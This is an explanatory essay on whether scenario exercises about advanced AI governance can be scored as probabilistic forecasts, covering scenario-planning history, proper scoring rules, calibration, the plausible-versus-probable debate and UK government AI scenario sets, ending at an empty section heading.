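# Whether scenario exercises about advanced AI can be scored as probabilistic forecasts

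## What scenario exercises and scored forecasts are

A scenario describes a course of future events, usually as a narrative with causes and dates. A probabilistic forecast gives a probability for an event that someone can later check. Governments, institutes and independent authors publish scenarios of how advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may develop and who may end up governing it, while forecasters give probabilities for narrower questions, such as whether a certain law will be in force by a certain day. The two practices developed in different institutions. Scenarios are usually judged by whether they make readers think of something they had left out, and forecasters by how accurate their probabilities are over many questions. Most AI scenarios lack the information a reader would need to judge later how much of them came true.

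### Where scenarios come from

Herman Kahn introduced scenarios as a planning tool in the 1950s, when he was a strategist at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force. He wrote out alternative paths to a nuclear war with the Soviet Union. *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios* (Millett, 2014) recounts that he used them to convince the Air Force that different sequences of events could lead to very different outcomes, some of them desirable. The word "scenario" came from the film business. *Defining scenario* (Spaniol and Rowland, 2019) repeats the story that Hollywood had replaced it with "screenplay", and that the humorist Leo Rosten offered the discarded term to Kahn, who liked it because it emphasised making a story over forecasting.

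According to the European Environment Agency, RAND's planners described states of the world in which a proposed weapon or strategy would have to perform. They wanted test conditions, which need not be likely: an airline that drills its pilots in engine failure does not predict that the next flight will lose an engine. Kahn later founded the Hudson Institute, whose text *The Use of Scenarios* takes a similar view. It responds to critics who find scenarios divorced from reality by saying that "the scenario is not used as a predictive device", and that nobody can be sure a story has departed from a reality still unknown. That is a fair reply, but if a story cannot fail as a prediction because it makes none, it also deserves no credit when events come to resemble it.

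The oil company Royal Dutch Shell has received much of that credit. Its planners began experimenting with scenarios in 1967 and produced a first set of six in 1972, on economic growth, oil supply and oil prices. They described a supply disruption and a jump in price, and within two years the Arab oil embargo had caused both. Cornelius, Van de Putte and Romani (2005), two of them Shell economists, recount this history in *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell*. They repeat the argument of Pierre Wack, a founder of Shell's scenario work, that forecasts tend to be wrong when a company needs them most, during major shifts that make its strategies obsolete. They write that scenarios are not predictions, and that their accuracy matters less than whether managers understand the forces at work. Yet they also attribute the method's standing inside Shell to its track record, which includes the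 oil shock, the price fall of the mid-1980s and the Soviet collapse, and they admit misses such as the rise of China. A track record is a measure of forecasting, and working out Shell's would require counting the scenarios that events never came to resemble, which Cornelius and his co-authors do not do.

### What will happen, what can happen, how to get there

A scenario is not always meant as a prediction. *Scenario types and techniques* (2006), by Lena Börjeson and colleagues, sorts scenarios by what the user needs to know: what will happen, what can happen, or how to reach a chosen target. *The field of scenarios*, by Goeminne and Mutombo, matches these questions to predictive, exploratory and normative thinking, respectively. FoAM's *Scenario methods* lists the two subtypes that Börjeson's team put under each mode.

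Predictive scenarios include plain forecasts and what-if scenarios. An example of a what-if scenario is that Chinese developers will catch up by 2029 if the United States lifts its controls on chip exports. Exploratory scenarios are either external, about forces outside the user's control, or strategic, about what might follow from the user's own choices. A normative scenario starts from a goal, such as an international inspection regime for AI in 2035, and describes a route to it. The route may preserve present institutions or transform them.

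Whether a scenario can be scored depends largely on its type. Events can refute a plain forecast, but a what-if claim can be checked only if its condition comes about. An exploratory scenario is only a claim that something could happen. If a normative scenario goes unrealised, that doesn't show anyone was mistaken, since perhaps nobody tried to bring it about. Kahn and his co-author Anthony Wiener would not have called predictions scenarios at all, but Börjeson's team included them because many practitioners use the word that way. The team also observes that one study may contain several types, so a reader of an AI scenario may have to identify the type chapter by chapter.

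Most scholars agree with Kahn. Spaniol and Rowland collected 405 passages beginning "a scenario is" or "scenarios are", narrowed them to 77 definitions and counted the words. "Future" occurs 85 times, "possible" 26 times and "plausible" 19 times. Neither "probable" nor "likely" is among the 26 most frequent terms. The count is somewhat biased because their sources came mainly from one school of scenario planning, Intuitive Logics, which works with plausibility. Crawford's *A Comprehensive Scenario Intervention Typology* also describes a French school, La Prospective, which builds on preferred futures, and a third school, Probabilistic Modified Trends, which uses probabilities.

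### The Intuitive Logics method

Intuitive Logics is nonetheless the most prominent method, and it best shows how a scenario comes to be written without a probability. Published versions have from five steps to fifteen or more, according to *Scenario analysis to support decision making in addressing wicked problems* (Wright, Cairns and colleagues, 2019). *Evaluation of some of the recent enhancements of the “Intuitive Logics” method* (Wright, Bradfield and Cairns) sets out the standard version, which has eight. Suppose a ministry has to decide how large an AI inspectorate to build by 2032.

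1. The team sets the agenda: the issue is the oversight of advanced AI, the horizon 2032.
2. Members write down driving forces, first alone and then as a group: chip prices, leaks of model weights (the files of numbers that make up a trained AI model), cheaper training methods, quarrels between Washington and Beijing.
3. They cluster these forces. Chip prices, leaks and cheaper training all bear on how many organisations can build the strongest systems, so they form one cluster under that name.
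4. For each cluster they define two outcomes that are extreme and still plausible. Three developers, say, or three hundred.
5. They place the clusters on a grid of impact against predictability and pick the two that combine high impact with low predictability. Here these are the number of developers (factor A) and cooperation between governments (factor B).
6. They name the extreme outcomes of both factors, A1 and A2, B1 and B2.
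7. They cross the factors, which gives four combinations, and sketch the world that belongs to each.
8. Sub-groups write the storylines, with key events, their order in time, and why each thing happens.

The result of the seventh stage might look like this:

| | B1: governments share inspections | B2: each government inspects alone |
|---|---|---|
| **A1: few developers** | Joint teams work inside a handful of companies | Each power protects its own companies and inspects them gently |
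| **A2: many developers** | A common register struggles to keep up with hundreds of models | Developers move to wherever the rules are loosest |

In the eighth stage, the sub-group assigned the bottom right-hand corner might write that a leak in spring 2029 gives dozens of small firms a leading model, and that by 2030 nobody can tell how many copies are running. The ministry then tests a small and a large inspectorate against all four scenarios.

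No stage of the exercise required anyone to say how likely anything was. The fifth stage comes closest because the team ranks factors by predictability, but it does so to find the least predictable ones. Wright, Bradfield and Cairns see another weakness, which is that people who reason forward from familiar causes and issues in the news produce plausible but not very surprising stories. One remedy they describe is to reason backwards from an extreme success or failure of the organisation's own aims to its possible causes. This widens the range of stories but still assigns them no probabilities. The ministry may need those probabilities later, when it has to choose a strategy. Cornelius and colleagues point out that no single strategy does best in every scenario, so planners need a rule for choosing one. One rule they mention is to bet on the most probable scenario.

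Scenarios about AI governance take three main forms. AI 2027, from Daniel Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, is a single dated narrative. *Introducing AI 2027*, by a member of the team, likens it to an "80th percentile fast scenario". The British Government Office for Science has published a scenario set, a group of scenarios meant to show how differently things could go. Its five scenarios describe AI in 2030. *Intelligence Rising* is a tabletop game in which players act as states and AI companies and invent the course of events together. All three are scenario exercises, a term that covers any organised activity in which people build, play through or discuss scenarios. They differ in how much they resemble forecasts. The dates in a narrative look like predictions, but the scenarios in a set contradict one another, so they cannot all come true, and the course of a game depends partly on who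 plays.

### Forecasts with a score

A scored forecast consists of an event, resolution criteria, a probability and a score. The ministry's factor A is too vague to be an event, because people could disagree about whether "many" organisations can build "the strongest" systems. A more precise version would be that by 31 December 2029, at least ten organisations will each have trained a model with more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations. Even this needs resolution criteria, which are rules, fixed in advance, for deciding whether the event happened. The person who writes the question has to name the source that counts (perhaps the public database of the research institute Epoch AI), decide whether a joint venture is one organisation or two, and specify what to do if the database closes. A forecaster then states a probability, such as 80%. After the deadline, someone resolves the question by applying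 the rules, then calculates the score.

Meteorologists needed such scores early. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wrote that the checking of weather forecasts had been controversial for more than half a century, in large part because nobody could agree on a scale of goodness. The scale that now bears his name is, for a yes-or-no event,

Brier score = (q − x)²

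where q is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Someone who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25 every time, which makes a handy yardstick. Anyone comparing scores from two places should look at the formula first, though. The course text *Scoring Rules* gives Brier's rule as a sum over all possible outcomes, which for a yes-or-no question counts the same error twice and turns 0.04 and 0.64 into 0.08 and 1.28 (the text also reverses the sign, so that higher is better).

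The logarithmic score is the chief alternative:

logarithmic score = −ln q if the event happens, −ln(1 − q) if it does not

Here the 80% forecast scores 0.22 if the event happens and 1.61 if it doesn't, and again lower is better. The teaching notes *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) list both formulas next to the absolute error, |q − x|, which rewards exaggeration even though it looks like the most natural measure of the three.

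To see why, take a forecaster who believes that an event has probability p and is deciding which number q to announce. With probability p she will score (1 − q)², and with probability 1 − p she will score q². Her expected Brier score is therefore

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

Under squared error, a forecaster who believes an event has probability p and announces q has an expected score of (q − p)² + p(1 − p), where lower is better. Her announcement affects only the first term, which is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so she gets her best expected score by announcing what she believes. A rule with this property is called a proper scoring rule. If she believes 80% and says so, she expects to score 0.16; if she announces 70% or 90%, she expects 0.17. Absolute error lacks this property. Her expected score is then p + q(1 − 2p), which falls as q rises when p is above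 one half. If she believes 80%, she would announce 100%, because she expects to score 0.20 that way and 0.32 by announcing 80%.

The logarithmic score is also proper, but it differs from the Brier score in how it treats probabilities near 0% or 100%. Suppose one forecaster gives some AI disaster a probability of 1%, another gives it 0.1%, and the disaster happens. Their Brier scores are nearly the same, at 0.980 and 0.998. Their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 6.9, and a third forecaster who had said 0% would get an infinitely bad one. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score, while Metaculus uses the logarithmic score. The choice of rule can determine which forecaster scores better when the events of interest are rare and very serious, as they often are with AI.

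### Calibration and discrimination

An average score combines two abilities, calibration and discrimination. A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as she predicts, so about 80% of the events she gives an 80% chance happen. Discrimination is the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't distinguish rainy days from dry ones. Someone who says 60% before every event that happens and 40% before every event that doesn't discriminates perfectly, but she is badly calibrated because the true frequencies are 100% and 0%.

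With the Brier score one can measure the two abilities separately. Kolassa works through an example with 64 forecasts, of which 30 came true. The forecaster used only five probabilities:

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Events that happened | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| 25% | 16 | 3 | 19% |
| 50% | 20 | 9 | 45% |
| 75% | 12 | 9 | 75% |
| 100% | 8 | 7 | 88% |

The average Brier score is 0.199, and up to rounding it splits as follows:

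0.199 = 0.012 (calibration error) − 0.061 (discrimination) + 0.249 (uncertainty)

The calibration error is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the frequency in the same row. Discrimination is the average squared gap between each row's frequency and the overall frequency of 47%. It lowers (improves) the score because it reflects how well the forecaster sorted events into groups that happen at different rates. Statisticians call this term "resolution", which is unrelated to resolving a question. Uncertainty is 0.47 × 0.53, the score for answering 47% throughout. This forecaster did 0.05 better than that, thanks to discrimination. The same record would get an infinitely bad logarithmic score, because two events happened that the forecaster had given a probability of zero.

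### How many forecasts it takes

The table also shows how little evidence there can be about calibration. A forecaster who gave eight events a 0% chance was certainly wrong if two of them happened, but if seven out of eight events happen after forecasts of, say, 80%, we can't conclude much.

Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster makes ten independent forecasts of 80%. The number that come true follows the binomial distribution: the chance of ten is about 11%, nine 27%, eight 30%, seven 20%, and six or fewer 12%. So about one time in eight, a perfectly calibrated forecaster will look clearly overconfident. An overconfident forecaster can also look well calibrated by chance. If events she gives an 80% chance really happen only 60% of the time, eight or more out of ten will still come true in about 17% of cases.

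A hundred forecasts are enough to detect a difference of that size. The calibrated forecaster would see 60 or fewer come true in less than one in a hundred thousand such sets. Smaller differences take more forecasts to detect. The standard error of the observed frequency is √(0.8 × 0.2 / n), where n is the number of forecasts, so estimating the true frequency at the 80% level with 95% confidence takes about 60 forecasts to get within ten percentage points and about 250 to get within five. A forecaster who also gives probabilities of 60% and 95% needs a separate set of forecasts for each level, unless the scorer groups neighbouring levels together.

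All of this assumes independent forecasts, and claims from a single AI scenario are hardly ever independent. If AI progress turns out slower than the author thought, then the automated laboratory comes late, and so do the job losses and the emergency summit, and what looks like a run of separate errors is largely one error. Statisticians have a rough correction. If every pair of outcomes has correlation r, then n forecasts tell us about as much about the true frequency as

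n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. With r at 0.3, a figure chosen only for illustration, ten forecasts are worth 2.7 and a hundred are worth 3.3. More claims from the same story barely help. A scorer would do better to collect forecasts on unrelated matters, or from many scenarios by the same author, and few authors of AI scenarios have written many.

Even that arithmetic requires probabilities, and the storyline from the ministry's workshop has none. In the storyline, a leak in spring 2029 gives dozens of small firms access to a leading model, and by 2030 nobody can tell how many copies are running. This includes a date and something like an event, but the sub-group did not say what makes a model "leading", who would count the firms, or how anyone could establish that nobody can tell how many copies there are. Nor did it indicate whether it thought the chance of a leak was one in three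 or one in three hundred. A forecaster could write criteria for the leak and assign it a probability. The claim that the leak leads to the loss of track is causal and would need different treatment. The story as a whole also has a probability, presumably a small one. Scenarios usually come without probabilities or resolution criteria.

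## Whether calling a scenario plausible is already a prediction

Many scenario planners leave probabilities out on purpose. They hold that a scenario about the distant future can claim only to be plausible. Critics reply that planners still make predictions but don't write them down. A scorer will find unstated forecasts in an AI scenario only if the critics are right.

### Outcomes that nobody can list

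The planners' argument has three premises.

1. Probabilities need a complete list of outcomes that exclude one another. Exactly one of them will happen, so their probabilities add up to 1.
2. The distant future holds outcomes that nobody can list, because nobody has thought of them.
3. Plausibility needs no list. A planner can take one story by itself and ask whether it could happen, given what she knows.

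If a list of scenarios leaves out possible outcomes, the probabilities assigned to those scenarios are wrong. In that case, a planner who wants to claim no more than she knows should say only that a scenario is plausible.

According to Derbyshire, Feduzi and Runde, in *Borrowing from Keynes' A Treatise on Probability*, Shell's planners avoided probabilities in the 1970s and 1980s because probabilities assume an exhaustive list of possibilities, and Shell was exploring long horizons in which much could happen that nobody had imagined. Derbyshire, in *Potential Surprise Theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning*, cites Shell's former chief economist Michael Jefferson for a more practical reason, which is that people focused on the numbers and lost interest in futures that seemed improbable but could do great damage. Millett adds that teams can usually agree that a scenario is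 plausible but rarely on how probable it is. A team could accept these practical points and still believe that every scenario has a probability, which it prefers not to discuss. The argument about the exhaustive list goes further, because if it is right, there is no such probability.

Ramírez and Selin, two scholars of scenario planning whom Derbyshire discusses, trace the dispute to cultural clashes between qualitative and quantitative work, between art and science, and between people who want to come close to prediction and people who think deep uncertainty rules it out. They would rather combine the approaches than choose between them.

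The planners also cite John Maynard Keynes. In a 1937 passage that Derbyshire and colleagues quote, he wrote of certain matters that "We simply do not know." His examples include a European war and the price of copper twenty years ahead. Both have short, complete lists of outcomes, since a European war either breaks out by a given date or doesn't, and copper either costs more than a given price or doesn't. Keynes was therefore pointing to a lack of evidence rather than an incomplete list of outcomes.

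Derbyshire and his co-authors develop that complaint with an example from Gärdenfors and Sahlin, in which Miss Julie may bet on three tennis matches. She has studied both players in the first match and expects it to be very close. She knows nothing about the players in the second. In the third, she knows that one player is a professional and the other an amateur, but not which is which. She might say 50% each time, on very different grounds. Derbyshire and his co-authors therefore want planners to rank uncertain factors by how much relevant evidence there is about each, a measure called evidential weight. The example shows that a probability leaves out this information, but Miss Julie still has a probability for each match. Over many matches like the third, her 50% forecasts would be perfectly calibrated, with no discrimination between winners and losers.

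The premise about the list has a similar problem. A probability for a single event needs only two outcomes, that it happens and that it doesn't. An unforeseen development may decide whether at least ten organisations have trained models above 10²⁷ operations by the end of 2029, but the number will still be either at least ten or fewer. A forecaster who overlooked that development may be badly wrong, yet her probability is well defined. Missing outcomes become an obstacle when someone divides 100% among four or five whole scenarios, because what happens may match none of them. The usual remedy is to add an entry for "other", which the economist G. L. S. Shackle rejected as an admission that the list is incomplete.

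### Shackle's potential surprise

Shackle developed a formal replacement for probability in the 1940s and 1950s, and he later wrote to Jefferson of an "essential unity" between his ideas and Shell's scenarios. In his theory, as Derbyshire explains it, a person rates how strongly she disbelieves in an outcome. She imagines that it has happened, while still seeing the world as she does today, and asks how surprised she would be. The scale runs from zero, for an outcome that seems perfectly possible, up to astonishment.

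The difference from probability appears when someone has a new idea. Suppose the ministry planning its AI inspectorate considers how many leading developers there will be in 2032, and then a colleague suggests an outcome that nobody had thought of. With invented numbers, and a surprise scale from 0 to 10:

| Outcome in 2032 | Probability before | Probability after | Surprise before | Surprise after |
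|---|---|---|---|---|
| A handful of developers | 50% | 40% | 0 | 0 |
| Dozens | 30% | 24% | 2 | 2 |
| Hundreds | 20% | 16% | 5 | 5 |
| One developer, run by several governments (new) | – | 20% | – | 3 |

When a new outcome is added, the probabilities of the old ones have to fall, but their degrees of surprise stay the same. Shackle thought the fall absurd, because thinking of a new outcome doesn't make the others less possible. He was right about possibility, but anyone who divided 100% among three outcomes was claiming that nothing else could happen, and lowering those probabilities corrects the mistake.

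Shackle's second objection was that frequencies come from repeated trials, such as coin tosses, but nobody can take a "crucial decision" twice, because taking it changes the circumstances. Derbyshire's example is Shell's decision to reduce capacity before the oil crises. Defenders of subjective probability answer that a degree of belief requires no repetition, and Derbyshire then relies instead on the problem that probabilities must add up to 1. Calibration doesn't require repetition either, because one forecaster's record can include an election, a chip shipment and a treaty, provided that she gave a probability for each.

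A decision-maker can use potential surprise to choose between strategies. For each strategy, she identifies the gain and the loss she pays most attention to, which are large but would not surprise her too much. For a large inspectorate, the gain might be averting a disaster and the loss might be ten years of idle inspectors. She then compares the pairs and picks the strategy whose trade-off she prefers. Derbyshire sees the same habit in Intuitive Logics.

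A scorer cannot calibrate surprise ratings, because a rating of zero doesn't correspond to any particular probability. Either side of a coin deserves a surprise of zero, and so does every face of a hundred-sided die, although one comes up half the time and the other once in a hundred rolls. But someone who gives an outcome the highest rating, meaning that it would astonish her, has effectively predicted that it won't happen.

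### Ranking stories without saying so

Critics of the view that scenarios are not predictions first argue that planners must prefer some stories to others, since they publish only four or five of the countless possible ones. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) explains how the office chose its first set, in 2023. The office gave each of five uncertainties two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. It discarded those that seemed implausible or incoherent, leaving 13, and experts then voted for the five they judged most diverse and informative.

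The critics are right that the cut from 32 combinations to 13 ranks them by probability, if only in two classes. But they are wrong about the vote, because experts looking for variety may well pass over a likely scenario that resembles one they already have and choose an unlikely one that doesn't. Readers can therefore infer very little from the vote about how the probabilities of the five chosen scenarios compare with those of the eight rejected.

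Shell's practice also included outright predictions. Wack, whose team wrote the oil scenarios, distinguished the uncertainties on which scenarios differ from "predetermined elements", which are developments already under way whose consequences have yet to arrive. He compared them to heavy monsoon rain in the upper Ganges basin, after which anyone can tell that the cities downstream will flood within days. Planners put a predetermined element into every scenario of a set, so if the expected consequence doesn't occur, every scenario is wrong.

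Then there is the reader, who has to do something. Say that a large inspectorate costs £50 million more than a small one, and would save £500 million if developers multiply and each government inspects alone, but nothing otherwise. A minister who cares only about expected cost should build it if

p × £500 million > £50 million, that is, if p > 10%

where p is the probability of that scenario. If she builds it, she acts as though p were above 10%, and if she doesn't, as though it were below. She can escape the question by looking for a policy that does tolerably well in every scenario. But then a great deal depends on which scenarios she tests it against. Hardly any policy survives a nuclear war, and her reason for leaving one out is presumably that she thinks it too unlikely.

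Some opponents of assigning probabilities to scenarios tell readers to treat all the scenarios as equally likely, so that they prepare for each one. Millett lists this among the opponents' standard arguments. It is inconsistent with their position, because "equally likely" is a statement of probability. If four scenarios cover everything that can happen, it means each has a 25% chance. If they don't, it still means that no scenario is more likely than another, which no one claims to know.

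Millett answers "Yes, when..." to the question of whether scenarios should have probabilities, and his history shows that practice always varied. Ian Wilson's team at General Electric attached intuitive probabilities to its four scenarios of the American consumer market. Wack's team at Shell attached none, and Wilson later came to agree with Wack's approach. Planners at the research institute Battelle used up to 24 factors with two to four outcomes each, gave every outcome a starting probability, and had experts judge how each outcome would affect the others. Software then adjusted the probabilities and sorted the resulting scenarios by how often they came up. Even with two outcomes per factor, 24 factors make almost 17 million combinations, so the planners needed some way to rank them.

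Millett claims that, among other benefits, probabilities make executives look at likely futures they dislike. Without probabilities, he writes, executives tend to focus on the scenarios that interest them most, which often reflect wishful thinking. Shell, by contrast, worried that people given probabilities would neglect the unlikely futures. Both claims are impressions from practice, and both effects could easily be real.

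Millett recommends using probabilities when four conditions hold: there is enough time and money, the team is comfortable with Bayesian probabilities (degrees of belief that people revise as they learn more), the organisation values quantitative methods, and its managers understand the strengths and limits of such numbers. These conditions all concern the organisation, not whether anyone can list the outcomes or has evidence about them, so they help predict whether managers will welcome the numbers but not whether the numbers will be any good. Millett draws on more than 100 of his own projects, most of them done with Battelle's method, but does not report how often the scenario rated most likely came true.

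### What people do with the word "plausible"

The practical case for plausibility assumes that the word frees people to think of more extreme futures than "probable" would. James Derbyshire, who had drawn on Shackle's work to defend plausibility, later tested this assumption with Dhami and other colleagues. *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (*Risk Analysis*, 2025) reports the experiment.

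They recruited 264 people with university degrees through Prolific, a website for paid survey participants. After a short training, each person studied diagrams of driving forces like those that planners draw in an Intuitive Logics workshop. One set of diagrams led to the monthly number of COVID-19 deaths in England, the other to the median British house price. Participants saw the figures for August 2021, which were 2,989 deaths and £264,244, and then gave a high and a low value for February 2022 (deaths) and August 2022 (house prices). Some had to give "surprising" values, some "plausible" and some "probable" ones. The diagrams were either simple or complex, so the design was 3 by 2. The main measure was the distance between the high and the low value, which on average came out as follows:

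| | "Surprising" | "Plausible" | "Probable" |
|---|---|---|---|
| House price, simple diagram | £174,251 | £100,123 | £66,413 |
| House price, complex diagram | £212,619 | £82,857 | £85,378 |
| COVID-19 deaths, simple diagram | 39,935 | 4,032 | 5,123 |
| COVID-19 deaths, complex diagram | 10,120 | 10,739 | 5,172 |

The word "surprising" widened the range in both domains. The effect size, d, is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, where 0.2 counts as small and 0.8 as large. For house prices, d was 0.66 compared with "plausible" and 0.85 compared with "probable". For deaths, it was 0.29 and 0.33, respectively. The complexity of the diagrams had no significant effect.

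"Plausible" and "probable" produced similar ranges for deaths (d = 0.19, p = 0.102, where p is the chance of a gap at least that large if the words made no difference). The exception was house prices, where "plausible" produced a wider range (d = 0.27, p = 0.039). Derbyshire and colleagues conclude from this that people do not tend to see plausible futures as very different from probable ones.

The figures support a weaker claim. With about 88 people per prompt, the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.1 to 0.5 for the d of 0.19, and from about zero to 0.6 for the d of 0.27. The "similar" result and the "exception" are thus nearly the same, and both are compatible with a modest difference between the words. The p-values are also one-sided, meaning they cover only gaps in the predicted direction. Two-sided tests would double them, raising the house-price exception to about 0.08, above the customary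 limit of 0.05, and the gap between "surprising" and "plausible" for deaths from 0.030 to about 0.06. That gap comes entirely from the simple diagram, where the standard deviation was three times the average, so a few enormous guesses probably produced it. The evidence that "surprising" stretches people's thinking is therefore weak for deaths, though it is solid for house prices.

After the task, participants rated how well eleven statements described the word they had worked with. Those who had worked with "plausible" rated statements about outcomes that follow from a compelling story differently from statements about outcomes that are likely to happen. They evidently understood the difference, though it hardly showed in the numbers they gave during the task.

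The participants were not experts on epidemics or housing, and they worked alone for about twenty minutes, while a real workshop may bring specialists together for days. They were also asked only for a "plausible" high value, whereas planners using Intuitive Logics look for the most extreme outcomes that are still plausible, and asking for the "most extreme" may itself widen the range of outcomes people consider. Still, those who claim that the word "plausible" widens that range now have to show that it does. If it doesn't, planners gain little by giving up probabilities. Derbyshire and his co-authors propose asking for surprising outcomes instead.

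### Two official sets of AI scenarios

One practical test of the dispute is the British government's 2026 set of five scenarios: Slow Burn, Open Frontier, Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. The Government Office for Science writes that estimates of their likelihood are "outside the scope of this report". In the foreword, Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, calls the scenarios tools and "not predictions", but then writes that it is "clear that AI will have a profound impact by 2030".

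The office goes further in one of its key findings, where it writes that the market for the most advanced AI is "expected to remain highly concentrated toward 2030". It scores each scenario from 1 to 5 for how widely the ability to build and use such systems is spread, with 1 for a near-monopoly. Open Frontier gets a 5, Slow Burn and Augmented Growth a 3, Take-Off a 2 and Transformation Economy a 1. The finding expresses a view that a concentrated market is likelier, which makes Open Frontier less likely, although the office presents its findings as themes that recur across most or all of the futures and asks readers not to take them for predictions. The office could not have reached this finding by counting scenarios, because only two of the five fall on the concentrated side of the scale.

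The office also makes judgements of likelihood when it explains its revisions. Slow Burn replaces a 2023 scenario called AI Disappoints, and the office says the change better reflects that AI is "unlikely to conclusively disappoint". It lowered Slow Burn's adoption score to show the lowest plausible level one could expect by 2030. Actual adoption could fall below that floor, but the office names no measure that would show whether it had. Capability has a floor too, because even the lowest score represents systems substantially more capable than those of 2026. Every scenario includes that progress, just as every Shell scenario included its predetermined elements, so the whole set would have failed if AI had stopped improving in June 2026.

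In its guidance on using the scenarios, the office follows the disclaimer more closely, telling officials to test their policies against all five. But the case study it offers as a model comes from the Department of Health and Social Care, which kept Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off and dropped the two scenarios in which progress slows. The department treated "high AI capability as a baseline assumption rather than a variable". In a stress test, it may be reasonable to concentrate on the harder cases, whatever their probability. But assuming high capability from the start leaves the health service without a plan for slow progress, which makes sense only if slow progress is unlikely or would need no plan.

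The Government Office for Science's earlier set, *AI 2030 Scenarios* (dated January 2024, published in 2025), also combines a disclaimer with a prediction. It says of its scenarios, "They are not predictions", but it also finds that a few large companies "are likely to dominate" the most advanced AI over the next few years. Most of its recommendations do not rely on such judgements. For instance, the office favours wider AI skills, arguing that all five scenarios look better with them, and that argument works whatever the probabilities are.

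This set also shows how little "plausible" can mean. The office left British policy out of the scenarios so that officials could test policies against them, and it admits that it is "implausible to imagine the UK government does nothing" before 2030. All five scenarios can therefore be plausible only if the government does nothing, a premise the office itself considers implausible. Since the government will act, events can't show whether the office judged the scenarios well. CFG, a private think tank in Brussels, likewise describes its AI scenarios as both "not predictive" and "plausible trajectories".

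### What each side has to concede

The dispute is about whether probabilities require a complete list of outcomes. Hardly anyone denies that the future holds outcomes nobody has imagined, but this rules out probabilities only for a list of whole scenarios that is wrongly presented as complete. Shell's planners had good reason to distrust such a list, but no equally good reason to refuse a probability for a single event by a fixed date. Anyone who defends their position today has to concede that the events inside a scenario can have probabilities even if its author gave none.

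The critics must also concede that the word "plausible" doesn't specify a probability, since it fits a one-in-two chance as well as a one-in-a-hundred chance. Nor can they infer a probability from the planners' choice of scenarios if the planners chose for variety. And readers couldn't tell from a number alone whether it rested on years of study or on nothing.

Planners who call a scenario plausible aren't predicting it, since it can fail to happen without proving them wrong. They do make a prediction, though a vague one, when they call a scenario implausible, because if it happens they were mistaken or at least have to explain their judgement. A scorer who wants to test planners' judgement should ask which combinations they rejected, and what they included in every scenario or described as likely.

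## How detail lowers a scenario's probability and makes it seem higher

Suppose a scenario makes twenty claims, each 90% likely and independent of the others. The chance that all twenty come true is

0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

so the author could believe every sentence she wrote and still expect, at odds of about seven to one, to be wrong somewhere. Adding a detail can never raise the probability of a story, and nearly always lowers it. Yet people often find a story more believable when it has more detail.

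### Twenty claims with a common cause

Suppose instead that the claims share a cause: AI capabilities will grow either fast or slowly until 2030, with an 80% chance of fast growth. Each of the twenty claims has a 98% chance of coming true if growth is fast and a 58% chance if it is slow. Taken alone, each claim is still 90% likely:

0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.58 = 0.90

If nothing else connects the claims, the chance that all of them come true is

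0.8 × 0.98²⁰ + 0.2 × 0.58²⁰ ≈ 0.53

Nearly all of this comes from the fast state, because under slow growth the full story has a chance of about one in 54,000. The common cause has raised the probability of the story from 12% to 53% without making any single claim likelier. It has other effects too:

| | Independent claims | Common cause |
|---|---|---|
| A given claim comes true | 90% | 90% |
| All twenty come true | 12% | 53% |
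| At least seventeen come true | 87% | 80% |
| Ten or fewer come true | under 0.001% | 6% |

The author can expect eighteen correct claims in either case, but a common cause makes her more likely both to get all twenty right and to get many wrong. The correlation between any two claims is 0.28, so by the rough correction for correlated forecasts, her twenty claims count as about three independent ones.

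A reader can't work out the story's probability from the twenty separate probabilities alone, because it also depends on how the claims are related. It can't be higher than the probability of the least probable claim, which is 90% here, and it is zero if the claims can't all be true together.

It also matters what the author means by 90%. She may have gone through the story in order, asking how likely each step is once the earlier ones have happened. In that case the 12% is exact, with no need to assume independence, because

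P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, given A)

and the same rule extends to twenty steps. In the example with two speeds of growth, these conditional probabilities rise along the way. The first claim has a 90% chance, the second has 93% once the first has come true, and by the tenth the figure is about 98%, since every success is further evidence that growth is fast.

### Which probability the critic means

A forecaster can assign a probability to the exact story, to one claim, or to a class of similar futures. For the ministry's storyline about the model leak of spring 2029, the forecaster might give 1% to that exact sequence, 25% to the claim that a leading model leaks by the end of 2030, and 40% to the class of futures in which dozens of firms have such a model by then, whether through leaks, theft or cheaper training. These invented numbers are consistent with each other, but quoting any of them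 as "the probability of the scenario" would mislead people who had another in mind.

The author has to define the class of outcomes that count as a match before the events happen. She might say that at least seventeen of her twenty claims must come true, or that dozens of firms must have a leading model by a given date, however they got it. Otherwise she can decide afterwards that almost any outcome roughly matched her description.

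Almost every detailed scenario will depart from events somewhere. Critics often object that events will not unfold as written, but this gives no reason to prefer one detailed scenario over another. AI 2027, with its dated narrative, was bound to get some details wrong, and so was any equally detailed story about slow progress. The objection would apply even to an accurate account of 2030 written today, which would look very improbable because it would contain thousands of details that could have gone otherwise.

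A critic would make a stronger case by attacking an assumption that many of the claims depend on. Showing that fast growth has a 20% chance, not 80%, would lower the probability of each claim in the example from 90% to 66%, and that of the whole story from 53% to 13%. The point about exact wording is still a fair criticism of readers who plan as though every detail were settled, such as a ministry that schedules its new inspectors for the spring in which the story places the leak.

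### The conjunction fallacy

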